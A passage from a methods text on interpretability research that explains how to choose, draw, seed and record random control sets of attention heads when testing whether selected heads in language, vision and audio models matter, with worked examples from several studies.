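Here $\bar E_{\text{size}}$ and $\bar E_{\text{layer}}$ are the average effects of the size-matched and layer-matched controls. In the first of Kadir and Sonntag's cases, the selected set's effect differs from the size-matched average by −0.229, of which −0.247 comes from the layers and +0.018 from the choice of heads within them. Averages over 20 sets are imprecise, but the selected heads did about as well as the average random set from the same layers.

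A control matched to one selected set may be a poor match for another. In Ultravox, the heads that Das ranked by mass have an average layer of 6.2, while the random draws matched to the selectivity ranking have an average layer of 22.8. Of the 100 mass-ranked heads, 84 are in layers that those draws never sample. Steering with the mass-ranked heads worked on 1.7% of trials, a lower rate than for most of the draws. Das does not claim that these heads steer worse than random heads, because that would require a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

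### Attention to the same input

Heads in the same layer can attend to different things. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much of each head's attention falls on the image and averaged this over each head set. Their selected sets averaged between 0.165 and 0.243, while the layer-matched sets averaged about 0.05. Blocking the image in a masking test therefore removes about a fifth of the selected heads' attention but only about a twentieth of the layer-matched heads'. The selected heads could outperform the layer-matched heads simply because they attend to the image more.

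To test this, Kadir and Sonntag built a control matched on both layer and attention to the image. They measured how much each head attended from the last prompt token to the image, averaged over 200 unrelated images, then ranked the heads by this average and split them into quintiles. They replaced each selected head with a random head from the same layer and quintile, never reusing a head or drawing from the selected set. If none were left, they took one from the nearest quintile in the same layer.

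The fallback rule is needed because few heads have high attention. Each layer of this model has 32 heads, so if each layer has its own quintiles, each quintile contains six or seven heads. When five selected heads come from a layer's top quintile, only one or two candidates remain there, and the other replacements must come from heads with less attention. The control is then closer in attention to the selected set than a layer-matched control, but may still have less attention overall. Anyone using this method should report the average attention of both sets, because "attention-matched" doesn't show how close the match is.

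Matching on attention removed none of the necessity effects that Kadir and Sonntag found with layer-matched controls. In the masking test, the four sets they ranked by attention from the question's tokens still beat all 20 attention-matched random sets. One other set beat all 20 attention-matched sets but only 19 of the 20 layer-matched ones. In the steering test, four selected sets beat all 20 attention-matched sets, although no selected set beat all of its layer-matched sets. Adding a matching criterion therefore does not necessarily raise the baseline, though with 20 random sets of each kind, some of these differences may be chance.

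Kadir and Sonntag also tested the rival explanation directly. They masked the 100 heads that attend most to the image, whatever their score, and found a necessity of −0.002, compared with 0.126 for the most necessary selected set. This test is useful when random heads are imperfectly matched to the selected heads, because the masked heads attend to the image more than any control could.

If the selected heads have a larger effect than random heads matched on layer and amount of attention to images, this rules out the possibility that any heads matched this way would have had the same effect. It doesn't show which part of the image the selected heads attend to, whether that depends on the question, or what they copy from there. Experimenters usually want to make claims about these properties.

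*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) built attention-matched sets differently. The model sees two images, one with a marked point and one with four candidate points, and must say which candidate corresponds to the mark. Zhang looked for heads through which tokens in the second image attend to the matching place in the first, and selected 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Random heads from the same layers sent 32% to 47% as much attention from one image to the other as the selected heads did. Zhang therefore added three sets per model with heads from any layer, matching each head to a selected head's total attention between the images. The pool excluded the heads best at attending to the matching place.

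Zhang first scrambled where the heads attended in the first image while keeping their total attention to it constant. On two of the three tasks, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points with the selected heads, but no attention-matched set lowered it by more than 6.8 points. The other comparison was a training experiment on the third task, matching the same part on two different objects. Zhang froze the model and trained only small corrections to the query and key matrices of one head set at a time, with these results:

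| Model | Before training | Selected heads | Layer-matched heads | Attention-matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.4% | 60.5% | 58.4% | 58.0% |

Training the 32 selected heads produces a gain of 28 points, but training random heads produces most of that gain. The selected heads' advantage over either control is only 2.1 to 3.6 points, although the confidence intervals exclude zero. Without the controls, the 28-point gain would look like strong evidence that these are the right heads.

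The attention match was not exact either. On the artificial images that Zhang used for matching, the control heads had 80% to 99% of the selected heads' attention, but on the photographs of the third task they had 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. The control heads also had more trainable parameters than the selected heads. The extra attention and parameters should have helped the control, which makes the selected heads' better results more convincing.

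Zhang concludes that neither layer nor attention explains the selected heads' advantage, and each control supports half of that conclusion. But the layer-matched heads had too little attention between the images, and the attention-matched heads came from any layer. If heads need both the right depth and enough of this attention to learn the task well, both groups would do worse than the selected heads, for different reasons. Ruling this out would take a control that matches both layer and attention, like Kadir and Sonntag's.

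### The size of what the heads write

Attention weights show where a head reads but not how much it writes into the residual stream, since a head can attend strongly to tokens whose value vectors are tiny. When Das weighted attention by the length of what each head writes and ranked the heads by mass again, accuracy on Ultravox rose from 1.7% to 20.3%. This was still far below the selectivity ranking's 99.0%, but it shows that output size affected which heads the mass ranking returned.

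If the selected heads write longer vectors than the random heads, intervening on them disturbs the model more, whatever the vectors contain. An experimenter could match for this by measuring the average size of each head's change under the intervention. With zero ablation, the change at position $i$ has length

$$\lVert \mathrm{head}(x)_i \rVert$$

and with mean ablation it has length

$$\lVert \mathrm{head}(x)_i - \overline{\mathrm{head}} \rVert$$

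where $\overline{\mathrm{head}}$ is the head's average output. The two lengths can be very different for the same head, so a set that matches under one type of ablation may not match under the other.

Matching the length of every head's vector exactly would still not equalise the total disturbance, because the total also depends on the vectors' directions. If 100 heads each write a vector of length 1, the sum has a length of 100 if the vectors all point the same way and about 10 if their directions are unrelated. The total change in the residual stream is therefore worth comparing too. If the selected heads still outperform random heads that match this total, the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference, which leaves its direction as the explanation.

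Zhang checked the residual stream after each intervention instead of matching output sizes, which addresses part of the same concern. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the first image in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on artificial shapes by 17.4 points, but it also pushed the length of the residual-stream vector outside its normal range in 49% of the items. Among the remaining items, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading the same attention evenly over the first image kept nearly all items in range and lowered accuracy by 18.0 points. This is much better evidence that where the heads attend matters, because it does not depend on items with abnormal vectors.

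### Shared keys and values

Under grouped-query attention, an intervention that changes a group's shared keys or values also reaches heads that the experimenter did not choose.

Zhang's training experiment had this problem, because training a selected head's key matrix also changed the keys of the other heads in its group. Training a random head could also change a selected head in the same group, which would make the control partly a test of the selected set. Zhang therefore repeated the experiment, training only the query matrices, which are separate for each head. The selected heads still gained 24.4 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.7 in InternVL3.5-8B, or 86% to 90% of the original gain. They beat layer-matched heads by 3.5 and 4.5 points and attention-matched heads by 2.1 and 4.3, so their advantage doesn't come from changing other heads' keys.

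Sharing a group can matter even if the intervention is confined to single heads. Suppose a selected head and a random head belong to the same group, and a strong attention bias points both at one panel of a comic. Both then average the same value vectors, though they may weight the tokens within the panel differently and they have different output matrices. This overlap could raise the random heads' steering success and make the selected heads look less special.

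One could exclude every head that shares a group with a selected head, but this may leave no heads to draw from. If the selected set contains one head from each of the four groups in a layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, all 24 other heads in that layer are ineligible. The opposite approach is to draw each random head from the same group as the head it replaces. If the selected heads outperform that control, access to particular keys and values is not enough to explain their advantage, which leaves differences in the heads' queries and output matrices. If the two sets perform equally well, the result is harder to interpret, since the shared values may be part of what makes the selected heads work.

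### Which heads to leave in the pool

The pool usually excludes the selected heads. If 100 heads were selected from a 1,024-head model and stayed in the pool, a random hundred would contain about 10 of them. Tighter matching increases the overlap. If all the selected heads were in a ten-layer band of 320 heads, a random hundred from that band would contain about 31 of them. The control would then include much of the effect it is meant to be a baseline for.

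Excluding the selected heads from the random draws has a small drawback, because the selected set is then compared only with draws from the remaining heads. If the ranking were pure noise and happened to pick strong heads, the remaining heads would be slightly weaker on average, giving the selected set a slight advantage. This matters little when the selected set is a tenth of the pool, but more when it takes up a third of a narrow band.

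It is harder to decide whether the random pool should include heads ranked just below the cut. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model that Gandikota and Bau tested, steering succeeded on 32.5% of trials with the top 100 heads and on 70.2% with the top 500. If the selected set is the top 100, the pool may still contain hundreds of heads that contribute to steering. The cut can also be arbitrary when heads have tied scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads of models trained to predict steps in proofs. Two models' lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. With ties like these, some heads in the random pool score as high as some of the selected heads.

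Keeping these heads in the pool tests whether the selected heads do better than the rest of the model. Zhang excluded them, which tests whether high-scoring heads do better than heads with clearly lower scores. If the score is useful, the selected heads will outperform the controls more easily in the second comparison, but the result gives less information about where to set the cutoff. A control drawn only from the worst-scoring heads, like Prasanna and colleagues' "bad" subnetworks, is no longer random.

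In Gandikota and Bau's experiments, the random-head baseline depended on the pool from which the heads were drawn. Gaze heads steered the answer to the chosen panel on 83.1% of trials. Random heads did so on 14.6% when drawn from layers 20 to 35, 14.7% when drawn from the "below 5%" pool, and 38.6% when drawn from the "below 50% (median)" pool. The gaze heads' lead was therefore 68.5 percentage points with the layer 20 to 35 pool, which the paper uses, but 44.5 with the below-median pool. Someone who had used only the below-median pool would have concluded that random heads steer at more than twice the rate of guessing.

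The reason for the high figure is unclear. Gandikota and Bau don't state what the percentages refer to, though it is probably the gaze score. A pool of low-scoring heads from the whole model would include many from the early layers, where there are almost no gaze heads, so depth may explain the figure. One draw may also have happened to contain effective heads. If "below 5%" means the lowest-scoring 5% of the model's 1,152 heads, that pool has only 57 heads, too few for a set of 100. Reporting the size of each pool and the rule used to select it would have avoided this uncertainty.

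Exclusions also matter when several rankings share one random control, because the control may contain heads that one of the rankings selected. Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with two earlier selections, "Image Heads" and "Localization Heads", and used the same random control for all three. The control excluded the gaze heads but not the other two selections. Of the top 100 Image Heads, 43 are also gaze heads, so any of the other 57 in layers 20 to 35 could be drawn as random heads. If all 57 were in those layers, a random set of 100 heads would contain about 14 Image Heads. This overlap may not have mattered much here, as Image Heads steered on 69.0% of trials and the control on 14.6%, but it could hide a smaller difference.

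Sometimes the random heads should come from the selected set itself. Das found that 71 of the 100 heads selected on Ultravox also ranked in the top 100 of its text-only base model. To test whether being shared made those heads effective, Das compared them with 71 heads drawn at random from the same 100. Random heads from outside the selected set would have been neither selected nor shared, so comparing against them couldn't have isolated the effect of being shared.

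The arithmetic limits what this comparison can show. If $s$ of $n$ selected heads are shared, a random draw of $k$ heads from the set must contain at least

$$s + k - n$$

shared heads. With $s = k = 71$ and $n = 100$, the minimum is 42, and the average is about 50. The comparison is thus between a set in which all heads are shared and one in which about 70% are. The 29 unshared heads allow a sharper contrast, because none of them is shared, while about 70% of a random draw of 29 heads are.

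### Matching too much, and matches that do not exist

Matching the random heads to the selected heads on more properties can make the control less informative. Suppose a score finds heads that attend to whichever panel the question is about, and that these heads matter because they do so. Random heads matched on attention to that panel would have the same effect as the selected heads, because the matching would give them the property that makes the selected heads important. The result would not show that the selected heads are unimportant.

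Statisticians distinguish a confounder, which influences both the selection and the outcome, from a mediator, through which the cause produces its effect. The random heads should match the selected heads on confounders but not on mediators. Kadir and Sonntag measured attention on unrelated images, so their control matches a head's general tendency to attend to images but not its response to the question. Zhang matched the total attention between two images and excluded from the control the heads that were best at finding the matching place. Both controls allow the proposed mechanism to differ between the selected and random heads.

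What the random heads should share with the selected heads depends on the claim. If the claim is that a score finds useful heads, then finding the right layers is part of the score's success, and a layer-matched control removes that part. If the claim is that particular heads within those layers cause the effect, the choice of layers is a confounder. The size-matched baseline tests the first claim and the layer-matched baseline tests the second, which is a good reason to report both.

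Matching the random heads to the selected heads on too many properties makes a tie hard to interpret, but it does not weaken a win for the selected heads. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, image attention is arguably part of the mechanism, since a head that never attends to the image cannot be needed for attending to it. Their query-token sets still beat the attention-matched controls, so heads with similar attention to images were not equally necessary. Too little matching makes a win ambiguous, because an unmatched property may have produced it.

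Random heads can't always be matched to the selected heads. Das considered whether Ultravox's mass-ranked heads left the model's descriptions unplaceable because those heads have high mass. Testing this would take random heads with equally high mass, but the selected set already contains the hundred heads with the highest mass, so no other set can have the same scores. The same problem arises for any property that a ranking uses directly, and partly for properties that correlate with it. Layer matching can fail similarly. If the selected set contains 18 of a layer's 32 heads, only 14 remain to replace them.

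The experimenter can still match other properties, such as depth, or compare selected heads that differ in the property, as Das did with the two halves of the selectivity-ranked hundred. If only some of the selected heads lack a counterpart, the experimenter can also leave them out and compare the rest with matched random heads. The result then applies only to the remaining heads, which may not include the highest-scoring ones.

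## Drawing the random sets: procedure, seeds and records

Once an experimenter has decided which properties the random heads must share with the selected ones, a short program can draw the sets. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. The program may put the same head into a set twice, or change the test items along with the heads, and the results will still look normal.

### The layer-matched draw

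The program draws a layer-matched set one layer at a time:

1. Count the selected heads in each layer $\ell$ and call the number $k_\ell$.
2. For each layer that contains selected heads, list all heads in order of their index. Delete the selected heads and any others that the design excludes, and call the number that remain $m_\ell$.
3. Check that $m_\ell$ is at least $k_\ell$ in every layer. If it isn't, the layer has run out of heads and needs one of the remedies described below.
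4. From each layer's list, draw $k_\ell$ heads at random without replacement, which means that a head leaves the list once the program has drawn it.
5. Combine the heads. Check that the set contains the right number of different heads, has exactly $k_\ell$ in every layer and shares none with the selected set.
6. Save the layer and index of every head before running the model.
7. For the next random set, restore the lists from step 2 and repeat steps 4 to 6.

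Every set that meets the conditions has the same chance of coming up, and the number of such sets is

$$\prod_\ell \binom{m_\ell}{k_\ell}$$

The five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small are heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11. Each layer has 12 heads, so 9 remain in layer 0 and 11 in each of the other two. The number of possible layer-matched sets is

$$\binom{9}{3} \times 11 \times 11 = 84 \times 121 = 10{,}164$$

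Huang's size-matched control instead draws five heads from all 144, which gives about 481 million possible sets. Only about one in 47,000 of these is also a valid layer-matched set, so drawing from the whole model and discarding mismatches would reject nearly every draw.

Huang drew 1,000 layer-matched sets from 10,164 possible ones, so about 950 of them should be different. The repeats are harmless because the draws are independent. Huang could have used all 10,164 sets without running the model again, because the effect of a set in this experiment is the average of its heads' individual effects, which Huang had already measured for all 144 heads. An experimenter who ablates or steers all the heads of a set together has to run the model for every new set.

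### Replacing heads one at a time

Huang warns against drawing the control set by independently picking a random other head from the same layer for each selected head. One random head could then replace several selected heads, and the control set could include selected heads.

In Huang's layer 0, each of the three selected heads would have 11 possible replacements, which gives $11^3 = 1{,}331$ equally likely outcomes. Only $9 \times 8 \times 7 = 504$ consist of three different unselected heads. The other 62% contain a selected head, a repeated head or both. The same code works in layers 1 and 11, where only one head needs replacing, so a test on a selected set with one head per layer would not reveal the problem.

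Excluding all the selected heads solves only part of the problem, because three independent picks from the nine remaining heads still repeat a head 31% of the time. If the program ablates the set with hooks, zeroing a head twice is the same as zeroing it once, so the control has too few heads and its effect will probably be too small. If the program averages individual effects, as Huang's does, the repeated head counts twice, and independent picks make the variance of the layer-0 average a third larger than it should be.

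The error grows with the size of the set. If 10 of a layer's 32 heads are selected, ten independent picks from the remaining 22 would produce only about eight different heads on average.

Some controls require going through the selected heads one by one, because each head needs its own match in a second property. The program must then remove each head it draws from the list before moving on. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this in a control that matches heads on layer and on the length of the vector they write. For each selected head, the program sorts the heads still available in that layer by how close they are in length, then picks one of the four closest at random. Fewer candidates remain for the heads matched last, so it would make sense to shuffle the order for every draw.

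The study keeps the selected heads eligible in all its random controls. A head is always its own closest match, so the first selected head has a one in four chance of being drawn as its own replacement. For the study's single-head sets, about a quarter of these controls would therefore be identical to the selected set.

With simple layer matching and $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, leaving the selected heads in the pool gives an expected overlap of

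$$\sum_\ell \frac{k_\ell^2}{H_\ell}$$

For Huang's five heads this would be $(9 + 1 + 1)/12$, or nearly one head in five.

### When a layer runs out of heads

If an experiment selects more than half of a layer's heads, too few remain for a layer-matched control. This happened in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences matter in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in total. To find "receiver heads", whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences, the study ranked heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the others. It then ablated the top 128, 256 or 512 heads and compared each set with an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

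Receiver heads are most common in late layers, and in some of these layers the top 512 included more than half of the heads. For those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as the control. In their example, 60% of a layer's heads are selected. That is 24 of 40 heads, so the control also needs 24, but only 16 are unselected. The control therefore consists of those 16 and the 8 selected heads with the lowest kurtosis.

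Bogdan and colleagues describe this as a 20% overlap, which is correct as a share of all heads in the layer, but the shared heads are a third of the control's heads in that layer. In general, if $k$ of a layer's $H$ heads are selected, a control with $k$ heads in the same layer must share at least $2k - H$ of them.

The control for these layers is no longer random, because only one set of heads fits the rule. Both conditions also ablate the same eight heads. If the selected heads matter, this overlap increases the damage from the control and reduces the difference between the conditions, so it can't explain why ablating 512 receiver heads did more damage than ablating the control.

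There are several other ways to deal with an exhausted layer:

- The experimenter can fill the gap with randomly chosen selected heads. In the example there are 735,471 ways to choose 8 of the 24, so the draws would differ. However, they would include some of the highest-ranked heads, which could hide more of the difference than the low-ranked ones do.
- Borrowing the missing heads from neighbouring layers avoids any overlap but makes the match in depth approximate.
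- A limit on the number of selected heads per layer, at most half, guarantees a match. The result then describes the limited set and not the original top $K$.
- A smaller $K$ is the simplest remedy if the intervention still has a measurable effect. It wouldn't have helped Bogdan and colleagues much, as their model lost little accuracy with 128 or 256 heads ablated.

Whichever remedy the experimenter chooses, the report should state how many heads the selected set and each control have in common, layer by layer.

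Random sets can be too similar even when a layer has enough unselected heads to draw from. If 20 of 40 heads are selected, the check in step 3 passes, but every draw returns the same 20 heads. If 18 are selected, two random draws of 18 from the remaining 22 share nearly 15 heads on average. If results hardly vary between such draws, it may be because the draws contain mostly the same heads. The average overlap between random sets is therefore worth computing, as well as their overlap with the selected set.

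### Separate seeds for separate purposes

A random number generator computes its sequence from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. An experiment on head sets can use random numbers to create or split the test data, break ties during selection, draw the control sets and sample the model's text. Each purpose should have its own generator and seed. Huang used seed 0 for the copying examples, 1 for the additions and 42 for the control draws.

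Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, describe a problem caused by using one random generator for both weight initialization and data order. They trained small transformers with 10 and with 32 heads per layer and compared them in pairs. Both models in a pair used the same seed and should have received the training examples in the same order. In an early version, the program drew the initial weights from the generator before ordering the data. The 32-head model has more weights and used up more random numbers, so the two models received the data in different orders and the paired statistical test was not comparing true pairs. Boya and colleagues gave the data order its own seeded generator, checked that the order matched within every pair, and reran all the comparisons.

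Drawing a random head set can easily change which test items a run uses. Suppose a program starts from seed 42, draws a random head set if the condition requires one, and then chooses 100 test items with the same generator. The run with the selected heads skips the draw, so it gets different test items from the control runs. Some of the difference between the head sets may then come from one group of items being easier. Comparing the item identifiers across runs would catch this.

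Text generation can cause a similar problem, because sampling a longer answer uses more random numbers. If the control heads are drawn from the same random number generator, the second random set depends on how much text the model generated with the first.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* computes all its seeds from one master seed, 1729, so it doesn't need to store a long list of them. The program joins the master seed and the name of a task into a string and hashes it with SHA-256. It then converts the first 16 hexadecimal digits of the hash to an integer and takes the remainder after division by $2^{31} - 1$. Selection, evaluation and calibration have different names, so they get different seeds. Python's built-in hash function would not reliably reproduce these seeds, because its value for the same string can change each time Python starts.

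For control sets, the name can include the draw number. The seventh set then doesn't depend on the first six, so the experimenter can add draws later or divide them between machines without changing existing sets.

Text sampling needs its own seeds. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 16 answers from their model for each of 32 problems, so the results would vary a little even with the same heads ablated. Using the same text seed for a given problem and attempt under every head set makes the runs repeatable, but the answers still can't be compared word for word because the intervention changes the probabilities the program samples from.

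### Choosing seeds before seeing results

The choice of seed can determine the result of the comparison. For one of Das's controls, five random sets drawn in the same way had steering success rates ranging from 0.8% to 65.0%. Someone who tried a few seeds could make the selected heads look much better than random heads, or no better, just by choosing which seed to report.

The experimenter should therefore fix the master seed and the number of draws in advance, draw every set, and save the sets to a file before running the model on the test items. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* follows this order when drawing word pairs. It measures how strongly a head set affects the model's preference between two words, and it draws 256 pairs before looking at the model's response to any of them. Pairs with weak or reversed effects stay on the list. An analysis that needs more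 computation uses the first eight pairs in the saved order, regardless of their results. If there isn't enough computing time for all the random head sets, the experimenter should likewise run them in the order of the file.

A random set that crashes the program or breaks a rule for valid output should also stay in the file, with the reason for its exclusion. Silently replacing such sets with new draws would remove the most disruptive ones and make the control look milder than it is.

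Huang made a similar commitment for a repeat of the whole experiment with 500 examples instead of 200. Huang ran the repeat once and reported the result, even though it weakened the evidence that the selected heads were specific to the copying task.

### Saving the heads as well as the seed

A seed may not be enough to recover a random set. The generator usually returns positions in a list, so the heads depend on the list's order. Suppose it returns positions 1, 5 and 8 for the nine unselected heads in Huang's layer 0. If the list runs from the lowest index to the highest, these are heads 1, 5 and 9, but in reverse order they are heads 11, 5 and 2. A list sorted by ranking score would give another set, which could change whenever someone recomputed the scores.

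Identifying each head by a single number can also be ambiguous, because programs may count heads in different orders. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, number 43 is head 7 of layer 3 if the program counts all the heads in one layer before moving to the next. If it counts head 0 of every layer first, then head 1 of every layer, number 43 is head 3 of layer 7. A new version of a library may also use a different method to turn the generator's output into a sample, so the same seed can select different heads.

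None of this causes a problem if the file lists the layer and index of every head drawn. A hundred random sets of 100 heads come to 10,000 pairs of small numbers, which take up almost no space.

Published papers often leave out the list of heads in each random draw. Das's appendix gives the score of every draw behind the main comparisons, but not the heads in it. Readers can recompute the averages, but they can't tell whether the best-steering random sets had heads in common. The files released with *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* include code, settings and the master seed, but not the heads from individual runs. Huang's result files contain the measured effect of every head, so anyone can recompute the score of any control set without running the model.

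### What to put in the provenance record

A provenance record is a stored file that links a reported number to the heads, seeds, code, model and data used to produce it. The table shows what one could contain for a single random set in Huang's experiment, using Huang's settings and an invented draw.

| Field | Example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, exact revision; 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0 | A name alone can refer to several versions of the weights |
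| Software and hardware | transformers 4.57.3, torch 2.8.0; CPU | Sampling and rounding can change between versions and machines |
| Code | Hash of the script; exact command | Identifies the code that ran |
| Data | 200 copying examples from seed 0; 100 for selection, 100 for testing; hash of the item list | Shows that every head set faced the same items |
| Selected set | (0,0), (0,7), (0,10), (1,3), (11,0); largest fall in log-probability on the selection half | Defines what the control has to match |
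| Pool and matching | Unselected heads of layers 0, 1 and 11; counts 3, 1, 1; no replacement | Allows others to check the draw |
| Draw | Number 17 of 1,000; seed 42; (0,1), (0,5), (0,9), (1,6), (11,8) | Preserves the set if the seed no longer reproduces it |
| Intervention | Zero ablation at the input to the output projection | Rules out the wrong hook position |
| Text generation | None; log-probability of the known answer | A sampled answer would need a seed, temperature and length limit |
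| Result | Score for every test item, as well as the average | Permits a new analysis without new runs |
| Status | Complete, or excluded with the reason | Keeps failed draws visible |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, for example with SHA-256. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so a reader can use a recorded hash to confirm that a script or data file is the one the experimenter used. A lost file can't be restored from its hash, so the record is useful only if the files survive.

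Huang's result files contain the seeds, the library versions, the numbers of examples and draws, and the effects of all heads. A separate document gives the model revisions, file hashes and commands for checking them. A "claim-to-evidence map" lists every quantitative statement in the paper and the field it comes from. Huang also ran each of the three configurations a second time, and the result files were byte-for-byte identical except for the time stamp. The main run takes less than three and a half minutes without a graphics processor, so it is easy to repeat.

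Exact agreement is harder with larger models, because a different processor or batch size can change the rounding. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* sets a tolerance instead. Before the program reuses saved measurements on new hardware or after important software changes, it repeats 12 stored cases, and each must match its saved values to within 0.002. The study never pools measurements from different hardware or numerical precision as if they were repetitions of one experiment, and its program saves the numerical setup behind each table to a file.

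Errors can also enter when numbers are copied from the result files into the paper. Das builds a results ledger directly from the run outputs and generates the figures and tables from it. A script then checks the text and stops the document from being built if it finds a quantity that it can't trace to the ledger. This catches typing errors and numbers left over from an earlier run. The check is especially sensible for a paper like Das's because a language model helped with the code and drafting, and such a model can write a plausible number that no run produced.

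Das's build check and Huang's repeated runs cannot show that a score is correct. A program that draws the same head twice will do so again when rerun with the same seed, and the wrong score will match the ledger. Someone else can find the error by checking the saved list of heads.

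## How many draws to take and how to place the selected set among them

Drawing a random control set takes a fraction of a second, but scoring it takes as long as scoring the selected set, so many experimenters score only one. Whether that score is typical depends on how much scores vary among random sets of the same kind, and this variation differs widely between models and between measures.

### How much random sets differ

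Das split each audio model's 100 selected heads into those that were also in the text-only model's top 100 and those that were not, then steered with each part alone. For each part, Das also drew five layer-matched sets from heads outside the selected 100. Each score below is the share of 120 trials in which the model described the chosen speaker, and chance is 0.167.

| Model | Heads | Five random draws, sorted | Spread | Selected part |
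|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 29 | 0.008, 0.158, 0.325, 0.383, 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.383 |
| Ultravox | 71 | 0.150, 0.200, 0.208, 0.217, 0.408 | 0.258 | 0.950 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | 0.133, 0.142, 0.150, 0.158, 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 0.075, 0.100, 0.167, 0.183, 0.233 | 0.158 | 0.975 |
| SALMONN | 26 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.083, 0.308, 0.383 | 0.350 | 0.592 |
| SALMONN | 74 | 0.067, 0.067, 0.192, 0.242, 0.450 | 0.383 | 0.775 |

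With 29 heads on Ultravox, the conclusion depends on which random set is drawn. The selected heads lead one random set by 0.375, trail another by 0.267 and tie with a third. Das reports that comparing against a single draw gave a difference with the wrong sign, which four more draws corrected. With 71 heads on the same model, each of the five draws leads to the same conclusion.

The spread shrinks with set size on Ultravox, grows sixfold on Qwen2-Audio and hardly changes on SALMONN. Averaging over more heads could explain the decrease on Ultravox but not the other two results, and Das offers no explanation. The five tightly clustered Qwen2-Audio scores are all just below the guessing rate, so perhaps none of those sets steers at all, which would make their scores similar. A wide spread would then mean that random sets of that size only sometimes contain enough effective heads to move the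 output.

Kadir and Sonntag found even wider variation when steering a vision-language model. Their steering score, CERS, can range from −1 to 1, and their 240 layer-matched draws scored between −0.34 and 0.84. For one selected set, the scores of 20 draws from the same layers differed by as much as 1.1. The random heads' attention to the image explained only about 3% of the variation. In the masking test on the same model, 250 random sets had a standard deviation of 0.007. A steering result may therefore need many more draws than an ablation result.

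The range of a few draws also understates how much random sets can differ. On average, the interval from the lowest to the highest of $R$ draws contains a share $(R-1)/(R+1)$ of the control distribution. This is two thirds for five draws and about 90% for 20, so a reported range is hard to interpret without the number of draws.

### Whether one draw can be enough

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, proposes a procedure for finding small groups of heads that carry out a task, and argues that one random draw is sometimes enough. The task is induction, in which the input contains token A followed by token B and ends with another A, and the model should predict B. Xu ablates heads and measures how often B is the model's top prediction over 2,000 such sequences.

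Pythia 1B's baseline accuracy is 4.05%. When Xu ablated one layer-matched random set of heads, accuracy rose to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more sets with other seeds. Accuracy across those eight averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Three follow-up ablations didn't reproduce the rise, and taking the suspected heads out of the original set didn't remove it. Xu found no consistent mechanism and attributes the result mostly to variation between seeds.

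The same check on two other models was less dramatic:

| Model | No ablation | Original seed | Average of eight more | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points |

Xu concludes that one seed is enough when the random set's effect is small and one-sided, but at least five are needed when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

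This rule is flawed because it uses a draw to decide whether that same draw is trustworthy. One of the five 29-head sets on Ultravox scored 0.158, which is close to guessing and makes the set look like a suitable control. An experimenter who followed the rule could have stopped there and never seen the score of 0.650. Even when the distribution is wide, a single draw often shows a small effect, so one such draw is weak evidence that the others would be similar.

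Xu also reports large control effects from single draws. Ablating OLMoE's four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but ablating four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%, a loss of 3.5 points. Xu suggests that these layers are full of heads with related roles. That may be right, but 1.30% could easily be an unusual draw, since accuracy stayed at or above 3.85% in all eight extra draws on this model. This comparison is only suggestive, because the extra draws were matched to a set chosen with a looser threshold and have different numbers of heads per layer. In a model of GPT-2 small's size, ablating one random set removed 5.5 of 16.1 points. By Xu's own rule both cases needed more seeds, but Xu treats only the Pythia result as needing them.

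Das takes the stricter view that a single random draw can't support a claim that the selected heads beat a matched baseline, but accepts that the choice of draw doesn't matter when the effect is ten times the spread. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to determine the spread. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, any one of the 250 draws would have been enough for their two strongest sets, but they could tell this only after taking many. Five draws seem a sensible minimum for a first estimate of the spread, though they are too few for a statistical test.

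### A worked example with ten draws

Das took ten layer-matched draws of 100 heads on Ultravox, with 300 trials each. The scores, in the order of drawing, were:

0.393, 0.283, 0.663, 0.200, 0.147, 0.177, 0.017, 0.007, 0.073, 0.543

The 100 heads with the highest selectivity scored 0.990.

The ten scores add up to 2.503, so their mean is 0.250. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.441. Dividing by nine, one less than the number of draws, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation:

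$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.441}{9}} \approx 0.22$$

The selected set is therefore

$$\frac{0.990 - 0.250}{0.22} \approx 3.3$$

standard deviations above the average random set.

Another approach is to rank the selected set among the random draws. The null hypothesis is that choosing heads by the ranking score is no better than drawing them at random from the same layers, which would make the selected set just another draw. Each of the 11 sets would then be equally likely to score highest, so the selected set would come first by chance with probability 1/11, or about 0.09.

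In general, suppose that $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected set. Under the null hypothesis, the selected set is equally likely to take any of the $R+1$ places in the ranking. Its probability of finishing in the top $b+1$ places is the rank p-value:

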